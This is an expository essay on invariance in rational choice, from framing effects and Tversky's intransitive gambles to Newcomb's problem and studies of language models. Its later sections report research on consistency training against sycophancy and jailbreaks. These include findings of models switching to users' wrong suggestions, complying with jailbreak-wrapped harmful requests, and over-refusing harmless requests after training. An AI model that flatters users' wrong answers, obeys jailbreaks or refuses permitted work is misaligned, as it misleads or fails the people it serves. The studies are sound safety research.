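People's values can also conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person in such a conflict should look at the decision from several perspectives, which different frames can bring out. He applies this to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but doesn't use it to explain simple risky choices like the disease problem. His argument is a good reason to consider several frames before deciding, but a weaker defence of someone who has seen only one frame and so hasn't compared the perspectives.

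### What participants say about their own answers

Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for their claim that people who notice their conflicting answers still want to be consistent. In two 1993 experiments by Frisch, 69% and 47% of the people who showed a framing effect in the disease problem said the two versions should be treated alike.

McKenzie and colleagues report three experiments of their own, not yet published in full, that also presented arguments for and against invariance. In the first, participants considered a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Some participants first read an argument that the two descriptions convey the same information, some read that the wording may reveal the doctor's attitude, and others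 read both or neither. The arguments had no significant effect.

In the second experiment, participants rated how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, and 45% gave different ratings to "85% lean" and "15% fat". When they saw the two descriptions together, only 15% changed a rating. They then rated how reasonable it was to respond differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 6.4 among those who had shown a framing effect and 3.3 among the rest. After everyone had read both arguments, the averages rose to 6.6 and 4.4.

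The third experiment used a version of the disease problem. In the gain frame, 71% of participants chose the certain option, compared with 55% in the loss frame, and about 20% of participants showed a framing effect. Those participants rated the reasonableness of answering differently at 1.3 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, while the others rated it at 0.1. The arguments, which this time were about perspectives instead of information, made almost no difference.

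These results undermine the claim that nearly everyone wants to obey invariance. They are weaker evidence about whether people should obey it, because a principle that most people reject on reflection could still be correct. The beef question also asked for a comparison with other beef, where it makes most sense to infer something from the wording. The second and third experiments presented opposing arguments together, so the arguments' effects may have cancelled out, and the third counted only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension test. McKenzie and colleagues note that Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got rather different results in 2022 using a different approach.

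### Tversky's gambles

So far the danger has been ignoring too little or too much. Ignoring small differences one pair at a time can also make preferences incoherent, as Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed with these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
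| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each probability only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles differed in probability by 1/24, about four percentage points. Tversky expected some people to ignore such a small difference and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance of winning when the difference was large. Someone who follows this rule, called a *lexicographic semiorder*, chooses a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e, but e over a.

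Ignoring small differences can be sensible when measurements are unreliable. An employer who cares most about intelligence might ignore IQ differences of up to three points and hire the more experienced candidate. If three candidates have IQs of 118, 120 and 122, and those with lower scores have more experience, the employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

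Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and selected the eight who seemed most likely to follow the rule. Over five weekly sessions, each made every choice 20 times. He counted a student as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they chose more than half the time. Six of the eight had intransitive preferences by this measure, and the result was significant at the 0.05 level for five of them. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

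Another student explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Tversky asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices. The student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

### Doubts about the cycles

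A person whose preferences are always transitive but change from time to time can appear to have a cycle. Suppose someone is equally likely to have the ordering a, b, c; b, c, a; or c, a, b. They will choose a over b two-thirds of the time, and likewise b over c and c over a. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and concluded that the data were compatible with transitivity if each student could have a different ordering. A 2006 Bayesian reanalysis by Iverson and two colleagues supported Tversky instead.

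The first student's figures show why the data are hard to interpret. No ordering can agree with more than four of the five choices in the full cycle, so for someone who switches between orderings, the five probabilities can't add up to more than 4. The student's proportions add up to 4.10 (0.75 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.85). With 20 trials for each pair, chance could easily account for the extra 0.10.

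It is also unclear how common the cycles are. Tversky selected his eight participants, so their choices can show that some people have cycles but not how many people do. He also tested 36 unselected students, and 13 of them met the criterion he had used for selection. But the criterion required only that a student choose e over a and take the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs. A student who meets it by taking the larger prize in exactly three pairs has no cycle in those five choices. For example, a student who prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, e to d, and e to a could have the ordering e, a, b, c, d.

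Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, presented each choice between Tversky's gambles twice and used changed answers to estimate how often people chose in error. When both prizes and probabilities appeared as numbers, they estimated that about 5% of 417 students had truly intransitive preferences among a, c and e. With prizes 100 times as large, the estimate was about 1% of 327. Most people whose answers were consistent preferred the gamble with the better chance of winning.

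The estimate was about 6% when people saw the probabilities only as pie charts, and under 2% when the charts also had numbers. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggest that a few people see two similar charts as equal and then apply an ordinary transitive rule to what they see. If so, the cycle comes from failing to notice small differences rather than from a policy of ignoring them. Either way, these cycles seem to be real but rare.

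### Chains of small differences

The threshold rule leads to cycles because "too similar to matter", like closeness between answers, is not transitive. Neighbouring gambles have probabilities too similar to matter, but a and e do not. An equivalence relation must be transitive, so if we count every neighbouring pair as equivalent, we must also count a and e as equivalent.

Treating small differences between whole problems as irrelevant would make invariance absurdly strong. Suppose a policy advises people whether to rent a flat, and a £1 difference in monthly rent must never change its advice. The policy must then give the same answer at £900 and £901, at £901 and £902, and so on, so if it recommends the flat at £900, it must also recommend it at £9,000. In general, if a chain of small differences connects every problem to every other, a policy that ignores each small difference must give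 the same answer to every problem.

An agent can avoid intransitive preferences by dividing the range of probabilities into fixed groups. Suppose it rounds the probability of winning to the nearest tenth, chooses the gamble with the higher rounded probability, and breaks ties by choosing the larger prize. Tversky's gambles then have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the agent ranks them e, c, d, a, b from best to worst. But the boundaries between groups are arbitrary, so the agent ignores the difference of 1/24 between a and b, while the same difference between b and c decides its choice.

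A different response is to question the transitivity of preference. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, argues that what he calls spectrum arguments give reason to doubt that if A is better than B, all things considered, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. These arguments use a series of outcomes in which each seems better than the one before, but the last seems worse than the first.

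### Approximate invariance

A policy that answers with probabilities can avoid both constant answers and sudden jumps by changing gradually. Suppose it recommends surgery with probability 0.20 under one wording, and each of twenty successive rewordings raises the probability by 0.03. The final probability is

0.20 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.80.

No single rewording makes much difference, but together they move the policy from usually advising against surgery to usually recommending it. If each rewording changes the probability by at most ε, n rewordings can change it by up to nε. To keep the total change within 0.03 over twenty rewordings, a tester would have to limit the average change to 0.0015.

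This is the worst case, because every change goes in the same direction. If each rewording were equally likely to raise or lower the probability by 0.03, the typical total change after twenty rewordings would be about 0.03 × √20, or 0.13.

A tester who compares only neighbouring wordings could easily miss the drift. With 100 answers to each wording, the difference between two observed proportions near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, more than twice the real change between neighbours. Comparing the first wording with the last would reveal the drift, since the difference of 0.60 is about ten times its standard error.

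A policy should change its answer if the rewordings gradually turn "a slight risk" into "a serious risk". In that case, the tester was wrong to count all the wordings as the same problem. Before calling a change in the answer a failure of invariance, the tester has to check that the first and last wordings mean the same thing.

Near-invariance, like exact invariance, allows cycles. A small change in probability can also create a cycle if one preference is nearly even. Suppose a policy chooses Ash over Beech and Beech over Cedar, each with probability 0.90, and Ash over Cedar with probability 0.51. If rewording the last question lowers that probability to 0.48, the policy's majority choices form a cycle of Ash over Beech, Beech over Cedar, and Cedar over Ash.

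## Invariance and the choice between causal and evidential decision theory

"A single global decision rule" can mean one decision theory applied everywhere, such as evidential or causal decision theory. These two disagree when an agent's choice is evidence about something the choice can't influence. A policy could follow either theory, or switch between them, and still make the same choice however a problem is worded.

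### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

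| Choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each prediction given the choice. If utility equals money, the values are

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory starts from the fact that the choice can't change a prediction already made. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

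One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up much richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. They can also accept that it is rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still hold that the act itself is irrational.

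### What a stable answer shows

Rewording Newcomb's problem doesn't change the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, or what the choice can influence. An evidential policy will therefore take one box under every wording, and a causal policy will take both. If a policy takes one box under each of a thousand paraphrases, its answer conflicts with causal theory, but the answer's stability is not evidence for either theory. The policy might also follow a third theory or have memorized the answer to this one problem.

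In most problems, the agent's choice isn't evidence about anything it can't influence, so causal and evidential decision theory agree. Choosing between flats is normally like this. The theories can also agree in a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the opaque box, when filled, contains $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. Taking one box has an evidential value of 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and taking both has a value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01, so both theories recommend taking both boxes. Evidential theory would recommend one box only if the predictor's accuracy were above 2001/2002, or about 99.95%.

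### A policy that takes one box and smokes

In the *smoking lesion* problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but the two are correlated because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Suppose everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, that 99% of smokers have the lesion, and that 99% of non-smokers don't. An agent who doesn't know whether it has the lesion values avoiding cancer at $1,000,000 and smoking at $1,000.

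These numbers match Newcomb's problem. Not smoking has an evidential value of $990,000 and smoking has one of $11,000, but smoking is better by $1,000 whether or not the agent has the lesion. There are four possible policies for the two problems:

| Policy | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | One box | Don't smoke |
| Causal | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Mixed | One box | Smoke |
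| Reverse mixed | Both boxes | Don't smoke |

All four policies are invariant if they give these answers under every wording. The mixed policies resemble the earlier policy that used one rule for medicine and another for money, except that here the two problems have the same numbers.

The mixed policies are not invariant across problems with the same causal and probabilistic structure. Two problems have the same structure if we can pair up their options, states and outcomes so that the utilities, probabilities and causal relations all match. When we pair Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, one-boxing corresponds to not smoking, and finding the million corresponds to avoiding cancer. In both problems, a common cause (the agent's character or the lesion) affects the choice and the state. A policy that takes one box and smokes therefore treats matching options differently.

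Requiring the same answer in both problems would exclude the two mixed policies but would not settle the choice between evidential and causal decision theory. Each theory uses only the utilities, probabilities and causal relations, so each satisfies the condition. So does a policy that averages the evidential and causal values of each option. The condition also allows a policy to use different theories in different problems. A policy could follow evidential theory when the opaque box may contain $1,000,000 and causal theory when it may contain $900,000, because problems with different payoffs have different structures.

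### Whether the structures really match

Some theorists think an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem. Under *functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent treats its choice as the output of a function and asks which output would give the best result. If the predictor works by modelling that function, a different output would mean a different prediction, so the theory recommends taking one box. On this view, the lesion problem has a different structure because the lesion doesn't depend on the function in this way, so the theory recommends smoking.

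An evidential theorist can reach the same combination through the *tickle defence*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. Suppose the lesion affects smoking only by causing a craving, and the agent notices the craving. If 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. Not smoking is worth 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000, and smoking is worth $201,000. Eells argued that similar self-knowledge would lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, the choice may still be evidence about the prediction, and the agent may take one box. Noticing the craving changes the probabilities, so the lesion problem no longer matches Newcomb's.

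Before we can say that a policy treats identical structures differently, we have to specify the structures. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues that decision theorists often leave key concepts vague and treat causal diagrams as informal aids. It proposes structural equation models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random term. These equations would make it easier to check whether two problems match. They wouldn't settle the dispute with functional decision theory, because someone still has to decide whether the output of the agent's decision procedure should be one of the variables.

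### How to divide the states

A decision theory might also give different answers when we divide the possible states differently. In this case the agent's probabilities stay the same however we divide the states, unlike those of Ahn and Ergin's agents, which depend on which events a description lists.

In the first table, taking both boxes is better in each state, so dominance recommends it. We can instead divide the states by whether the prediction is right:

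| Choice | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither option dominates the other. Dominance under one accurate division of the states is not enough to justify a choice. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort if they are going to pass, and also if they are going to fail. Not studying dominates studying under this division, but studying makes passing more likely. Dominance is a good guide only when the choice doesn't influence the state. This rules out dividing the states by whether the student passes, and also by whether the prediction is right, because once the predictor has made its prediction, the agent's choice determines whether it is right.

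The same difficulty affects the simplest formula for expected utility, which multiplies an option's utility in each state by the state's unconditional probability. If q is 1/2, dividing the states by what was predicted gives $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. Dividing them by whether the prediction is right gives $990,000 and $11,000, respectively. If each state instead specifies exactly how well things turn out for the agent, every option has the same expected utility.

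Richard Jeffrey's formula for evidential theory avoids this problem. It gives an option A the value

V(A) = P(S₁|A)V(A & S₁) + … + P(Sₙ|A)V(A & Sₙ),

where P(S|A) is the probability of state S given A. To see why the division doesn't matter, split a state S into T and U. The formula also applies to A & S, so

V(A & S) = P(T|A & S)V(A & T) + P(U|A & S)V(A & U).

Multiplying both sides by P(S|A) gives

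P(S|A)V(A & S) = P(T|A)V(A & T) + P(U|A)V(A & U).

The total therefore stays the same when we split a state. We can split any two divisions further until they match, so they give the same total. In Newcomb's problem, both tables give $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this property to argue for evidential theory. If the value of any proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities, then an act's value is its evidential expected utility. A causal theorist can reply that this measures how welcome the news of the act would be, not how much good the act would do.

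Causal theorists have two ways to avoid depending on an arbitrary division. One is to specify the division. David Lewis used *dependency hypotheses*, each of which says exactly how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its choice. Newcomb's problem has two:

- One box would give $1,000,000, and both would give $1,001,000.
- One box would give nothing, and both would give $1,000.

The agent's choice doesn't affect which of these is true, so the simple formula can use their unconditional probabilities. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000.

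The other way is to change the formula. Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability that a state would obtain if the agent performed the act. If the agent took one box, the prediction would be right with probability q. If the agent took both, it would be right with probability 1 − q. The second table then gives $1,000,000q for one box and

(1 − q) × $1,000 + q × $1,001,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

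for both, which agrees with the first table. This formula still doesn't work for every division, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causal formulas by Howard Sobel and James Joyce that do. Invariance to the division of states is therefore a reason to reject the simple formula under arbitrary divisions, but not a reason to prefer evidential theory to causal theory.

Joyce also proved a representation theorem that yields either theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities, so coherence conditions need not determine which one to adopt. Some sets of axioms do favour one theory. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) identifies where familiar counterexamples to a naive form of evidential theory violate the axioms that Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker used as a foundation for it.

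### Language models on Newcomb-like questions

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, the current version has 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. In the 2024 study, models that did better on the capability questions were more likely to take one box.

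Models have since almost mastered the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answered 98% of them correctly. But a model that knows what each theory recommends may not follow either. A separate benchmark in the same index tests whether models' probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions are logically consistent, and even the best models score well below its estimated ceiling.

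The attitude questions measure how often a model's answers match evidential theory. A high share of matches doesn't show that a model applies one theory throughout, because the remaining answers may follow a different rule. Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. She thinks evidential and functional decision theory agree on 13 of them, so switching to functional theory wouldn't explain those departures. One of the 13 resembles a smoking lesion problem in which both theories recommend smoking, evidential theory because of the tickle defence. The model chose the equivalent of not smoking. Cooper left out 16 other questions because they also measured something else. One asked whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a training program will make an agent favour causal theory, and a model could answer "no" without favouring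 causal theory itself.

An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, found something like the mixed policy. All seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion problem, one model declined to answer and the other six chose to smoke, five of them with high confidence. These results are consistent with functional decision theory, but also with the models having learned a popular answer to each of two famous puzzles.

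The follow-up question about a $1,001 box suggests that at least one model wasn't applying any of the three theories consistently. Grok 4 calculated values of about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, as in the example above, but still took one box. DeepSeek V3.2 did the same calculation and switched to both. At 99% accuracy, evidential, causal and functional decision theory all recommend taking both boxes, although the post calls Grok's answer more principled. The test used single prompts, and the question didn't state the predictor's accuracy, so a model that assumed a perfect predictor could reasonably keep to one box.

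### Similar players and reworded similarity

A prisoner's dilemma between similar players creates the same conflict as Newcomb's problem. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but a player who cooperates has evidence that the other will cooperate too. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 and the other got nothing.

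In many of their explanations, the models treated a similarity of s as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 2s and defection a payoff of 1, so an evidential agent should cooperate when s is above 50%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as causal decision theory recommends.

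Kundu and colleagues then tested five of the models on variations of the problem. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 did not qualitatively change the results, as both theories require. When mutual cooperation was worth 5 points, the evidential threshold fell to 20%, and the models that responded steadily to similarity began cooperating at lower levels of similarity. These results suggest that some models apply roughly the same rule across related problems. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* also reports that models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy of themselves, so their cooperation depended on the correlation rather than on whether the other player was called a copy.

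Rewording had a larger effect on some models. When the prompt described the other player as, for example, 30% different instead of 70% similar, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before. Gemma 4 stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had sometimes cooperated, always defected. Each setting had only ten samples, too few for small changes to mean much, but these changes were large. The two wordings may not describe the same problem, however. Kundu and colleagues had already revised their original prompt because models interpreted "similar" in several incompatible ways, and "different" may be ambiguous too.

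Responses to a single prompt also varied. At 60% similarity, one Gemma response argued that defection was dominant, while another calculated an expected payoff from the correlation and cooperated. Even perfect invariance would allow this variation, because a policy could use causal reasoning 30% of the time and evidential reasoning 70% of the time under every wording.

### Training that favours causal reasoning

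Training can change which decision theory a model appears to follow, but more on some questions than others. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, an experiment from August 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 by reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. They scored each response against other responses to the same prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A player who cooperated lost one point and gave the other player two, so defectors scored higher than cooperators within any group, although a group of all cooperators would have scored higher than a group of all defectors.

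After training, 24 of Kimi's answers to the 130 attitude questions had moved from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 had moved the other way. The shift also depended on how the researchers raised the issue. When asked whether cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin was irrational, Kimi said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating in this dilemma, recommended irrational behaviour there, it said yes in none of 20 samples before or after training. The two questions aren't paraphrases, so an invariant policy could give both answers. But if cooperating is irrational and the forum recommends it, then the forum recommends something irrational. The trained model usually agreed that cooperating is irrational but rejected that conclusion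 about the forum.

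## Training language models to ignore rewording and cues

The reinforcement learning that shifted Kimi's answers scored each response by its payoff. *Consistency training* scores responses by whether they agree with each other, so researchers can use it without knowing the correct answer to any question. Invariance doesn't logically imply wider coherence, but the two might occur together in practice. If they do, training models for invariance should also make them more coherent in other ways.

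### A condition on pairs and a condition on triples

Pres and colleagues give a general objective that covers many of the existing methods. Take prompts x₁, …, xₙ and the model's answers y₁, …, yₙ. Choose a relation R that prompts may have to each other, and a relation S that their answers should then have. The score is

φ = −1 if R holds among the prompts but S fails among the answers, and φ = 0 otherwise.

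Training raises the average score over many groups of prompts.

Paraphrase invariance is defined on pairs, where R holds when x₁ and x₂ are wordings of the same question and S holds when y₁ = y₂. Transitivity needs triples. For the three flats, R holds when the prompts ask about Ash or Beech, Beech or Cedar, and Cedar or Ash, and S holds when the answers form neither of the two cycles. The cyclic policy scores 0 on every pair of paraphrases and −1 on the triple, so training on paraphrases alone does not penalize the cycle.

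Transitivity cannot be tested by looking at only two answers at a time. The answers Ash over Beech, Beech over Cedar, and Cedar over Ash form a cycle, but any two of them fit an ordering. The first two fit Ash, Beech, Cedar, the last two fit Beech, Cedar, Ash, and the first and third fit Cedar, Ash, Beech. A test that looks at two answers at a time and passes every ordering must therefore pass the cycle too. Independence can be tested with pairs of answers, but each pair must cover two different problems, such as a choice between gambles A and B and the same choice after both are mixed with C.

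The score also penalises randomness, because it compares sampled answers. Suppose a policy recommends surgery with probability 0.6 under every wording. It is perfectly invariant, but two of its answers agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so its average score is −0.48. To score 0, it would have to give the same answer every time. An objective that compared the probabilities instead would not require this.

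### Five ways to match answers

Most experiments use a narrower relation than paraphrase. They compare a *clean* prompt, which asks a question, with a *wrapped* prompt, which adds a *cue* such as "I think the answer is B". *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to change its answer to agree with the user. A *jailbreak* is a wrapper, such as a role-playing game, that changes a model's answer by getting it to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

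Researchers have tried to match the model's behaviour on the two prompts at several points:

- *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced, matches the output. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to write the same answer, token by token, in response to the wrapped prompt. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)
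- *Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. It reduces the squared distance between the activations on the wrapped prompt and those of the original model on the clean one, over the text at the end that both prompts share.
- *Attention consistency training* (AttCT) matches attention patterns, which measure how much each part of the model draws on each earlier token.
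- *Rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT) matches frequencies. The model answers both prompts many times, and reinforcement learning pushes it to give the cued option as often with the cue as without it.
- *On-policy consistency training* (OPCT) starts from the model's own answer to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean prompt and rates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training then moves the model's token probabilities towards the copy's.

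The reward in RMCT shows how rate matching works. Let p be the share of answers that give the cued option with the cue, and q the share without it. An answer earns

−(p − q)(y − p),

where y is 1 if the answer gives the cued option and 0 if it doesn't. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, answers that follow the cue earn −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16 and the others earn 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so training makes following the cue rarer. When p = q, every answer earns 0. Unlike the sampled score above, this reward accepts a policy that answers at random, as long as the cue doesn't change the odds.

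Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea behind ACT by copying the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The largest model in their experiments was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode turned off. They trained separate versions against sycophancy and against jailbreaks:

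| Measure | Before training | ACT | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids a wrong answer that the user suggests | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Correct on the same questions without a suggestion | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Complies with a harmful request inside a jailbreak | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

The model was already fairly resistant to suggestions, so there was little room for improvement, and ACT's gain is within the margin of error. The smaller Gemma 3 4B improved more, from 62.1% to 73.3% with ACT and to 74.0% with BCT.

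BCT removed almost all of the jailbreaks' effect, but the model then also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last row, a test of only 105 prompts. Those requests resemble jailbreaks in style but not in what they ask for, so the model had started to treat different problems alike. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary training data on harmless requests would correct this.

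BCT and ACT also seem to produce similar behaviour by changing the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, and ACT barely improved the match between output tokens. Two models can therefore become similarly invariant while processing the prompts differently.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fine-tuning on stored answers leads models to memorise surface features of the training examples. They compared BCT with on-policy consistency training (OPCT) on three families of models. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. BCT also lowered performance elsewhere, in one case by 28 points on a mathematics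 test. OPCT largely avoided these losses.

Han and colleagues also used OPCT to teach a model to bring up a safety fact unprompted. They gave the fact to the frozen copy but not to the model being trained. Here the difference between the two prompts is plainly relevant. The training procedure works the same way in both cases, so the researchers alone decide which differences a model should ignore.

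### A comparison on the same data

The originators of BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT had each used their own models, data and tests. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained all four on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. They used two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every training cue suggested an answer and came before the question. The tests used different questions, with the trained kind of cue and five others:

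- an earlier answer that the model seems to have given
- a distracting fact about the cued option
- worked examples with wrong answers
- an argument for the cued option
- small squares that mark the answer in worked examples and the cued option in the question

The table shows how often a model switched to the wrong option that a cue suggested, as a share of the questions it got right with no cue:

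| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue, but they reduced the effect of other cues less. On Gemma, for example, BCT removed about three quarters of the trained cue's effect and less than a quarter of the others'. RMCT transferred best, but on Gemma this is partly because the model came to answer D more often, giving it on 54% of questions without a cue. This bias makes the model appear to resist any cue that names another letter.

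Training against one cue can strengthen another. After BCT, the share of questions on which Gemma followed the distracting argument rose from 74% to 82%, and Llama's share rose from 51% to 74%. Llama's average across the cues it wasn't trained against stayed at 42% only because this increase offset decreases on the others.

### Moving the cue

Gupta and colleagues also moved the cue to other places in the prompt. This table shows how much of the cue's harmful effect each method removed on Llama:

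| Method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

The negative figures mean BCT made Llama more likely to follow a late cue than it was before training. On Gemma, too, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt. Late cues are stronger on average, but the gap remained when Gupta and colleagues compared only cues the original model followed about equally often.

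Changing the cue's wording mattered much less than changing its position. When the cue came before the options, the training reduced the effect of three unfamiliar wordings about as much as that of three familiar ones, or more in the case of BCT on Llama. The models therefore generalised across paraphrases of the cue, but not to the same sentence placed a few lines further down.

When each training cue appeared at one of the four positions at random, BCT also worked for cues at the end of the prompt on both models. But on Llama, this halved the improvement for cues before the question. In this case, BCT produced invariance to late cues only when the training data included them.

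### Correct cues lose influence too

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, and training can make a model less likely to follow correct suggestions too. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training, and added a cue naming either the correct answer or another wrong option. Before ACT, Llama followed the correct cue 66% of the time and the wrong one 57% of the time. After ACT, it followed them 18% and 15% of the time. Across both models and all four methods, the correct cue's influence fell by between 2 percentage points less and 7 points more than the wrong cue's.

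The objectives reward this, since ignoring the cue minimises all of them. In BCT, the training target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt. When the cue in the training data named the correct answer, this target differed from that answer in 144 of 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

Like a doctor's choice between survival and mortality rates, a cue can carry information. Suppose that a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4, and a user who is right 80% of the time suggests B. The probability of B should then be

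(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73,

so the model should switch to B. If the user is right half the time, the probability stays at 0.4 and the model should keep A. In the training data, only about 20% of the cues were correct, so a model trained on them had little reason to trust suggestions.

Gupta and colleagues tried to build this reasoning into BCT. One version chose targets as if cues were right 80% of the time. Another used the correct answers to keep good targets and repair bad ones. They called a method selective if helpful cues lost at most half as much influence as harmful ones, a ratio of 0.5 or less. On Gemma, the ratio was 1.26 for ordinary BCT, 1.45 for the first version and 1.06 for the second, so neither version was close to selective. Gupta and colleagues point to a different approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, who trained models with cues that were right half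 the time and rewarded correct answers. These models kept their performance when the cue was right, but the method requires knowing the answers, which consistency training is meant to avoid.

### The circuit that stays in use

Gupta and colleagues had earlier traced cue-following to a few *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text. "Reader" heads pick up the cued letter, and "writer" heads carry much of its effect on the answer. This circuit exists before any instruction training.

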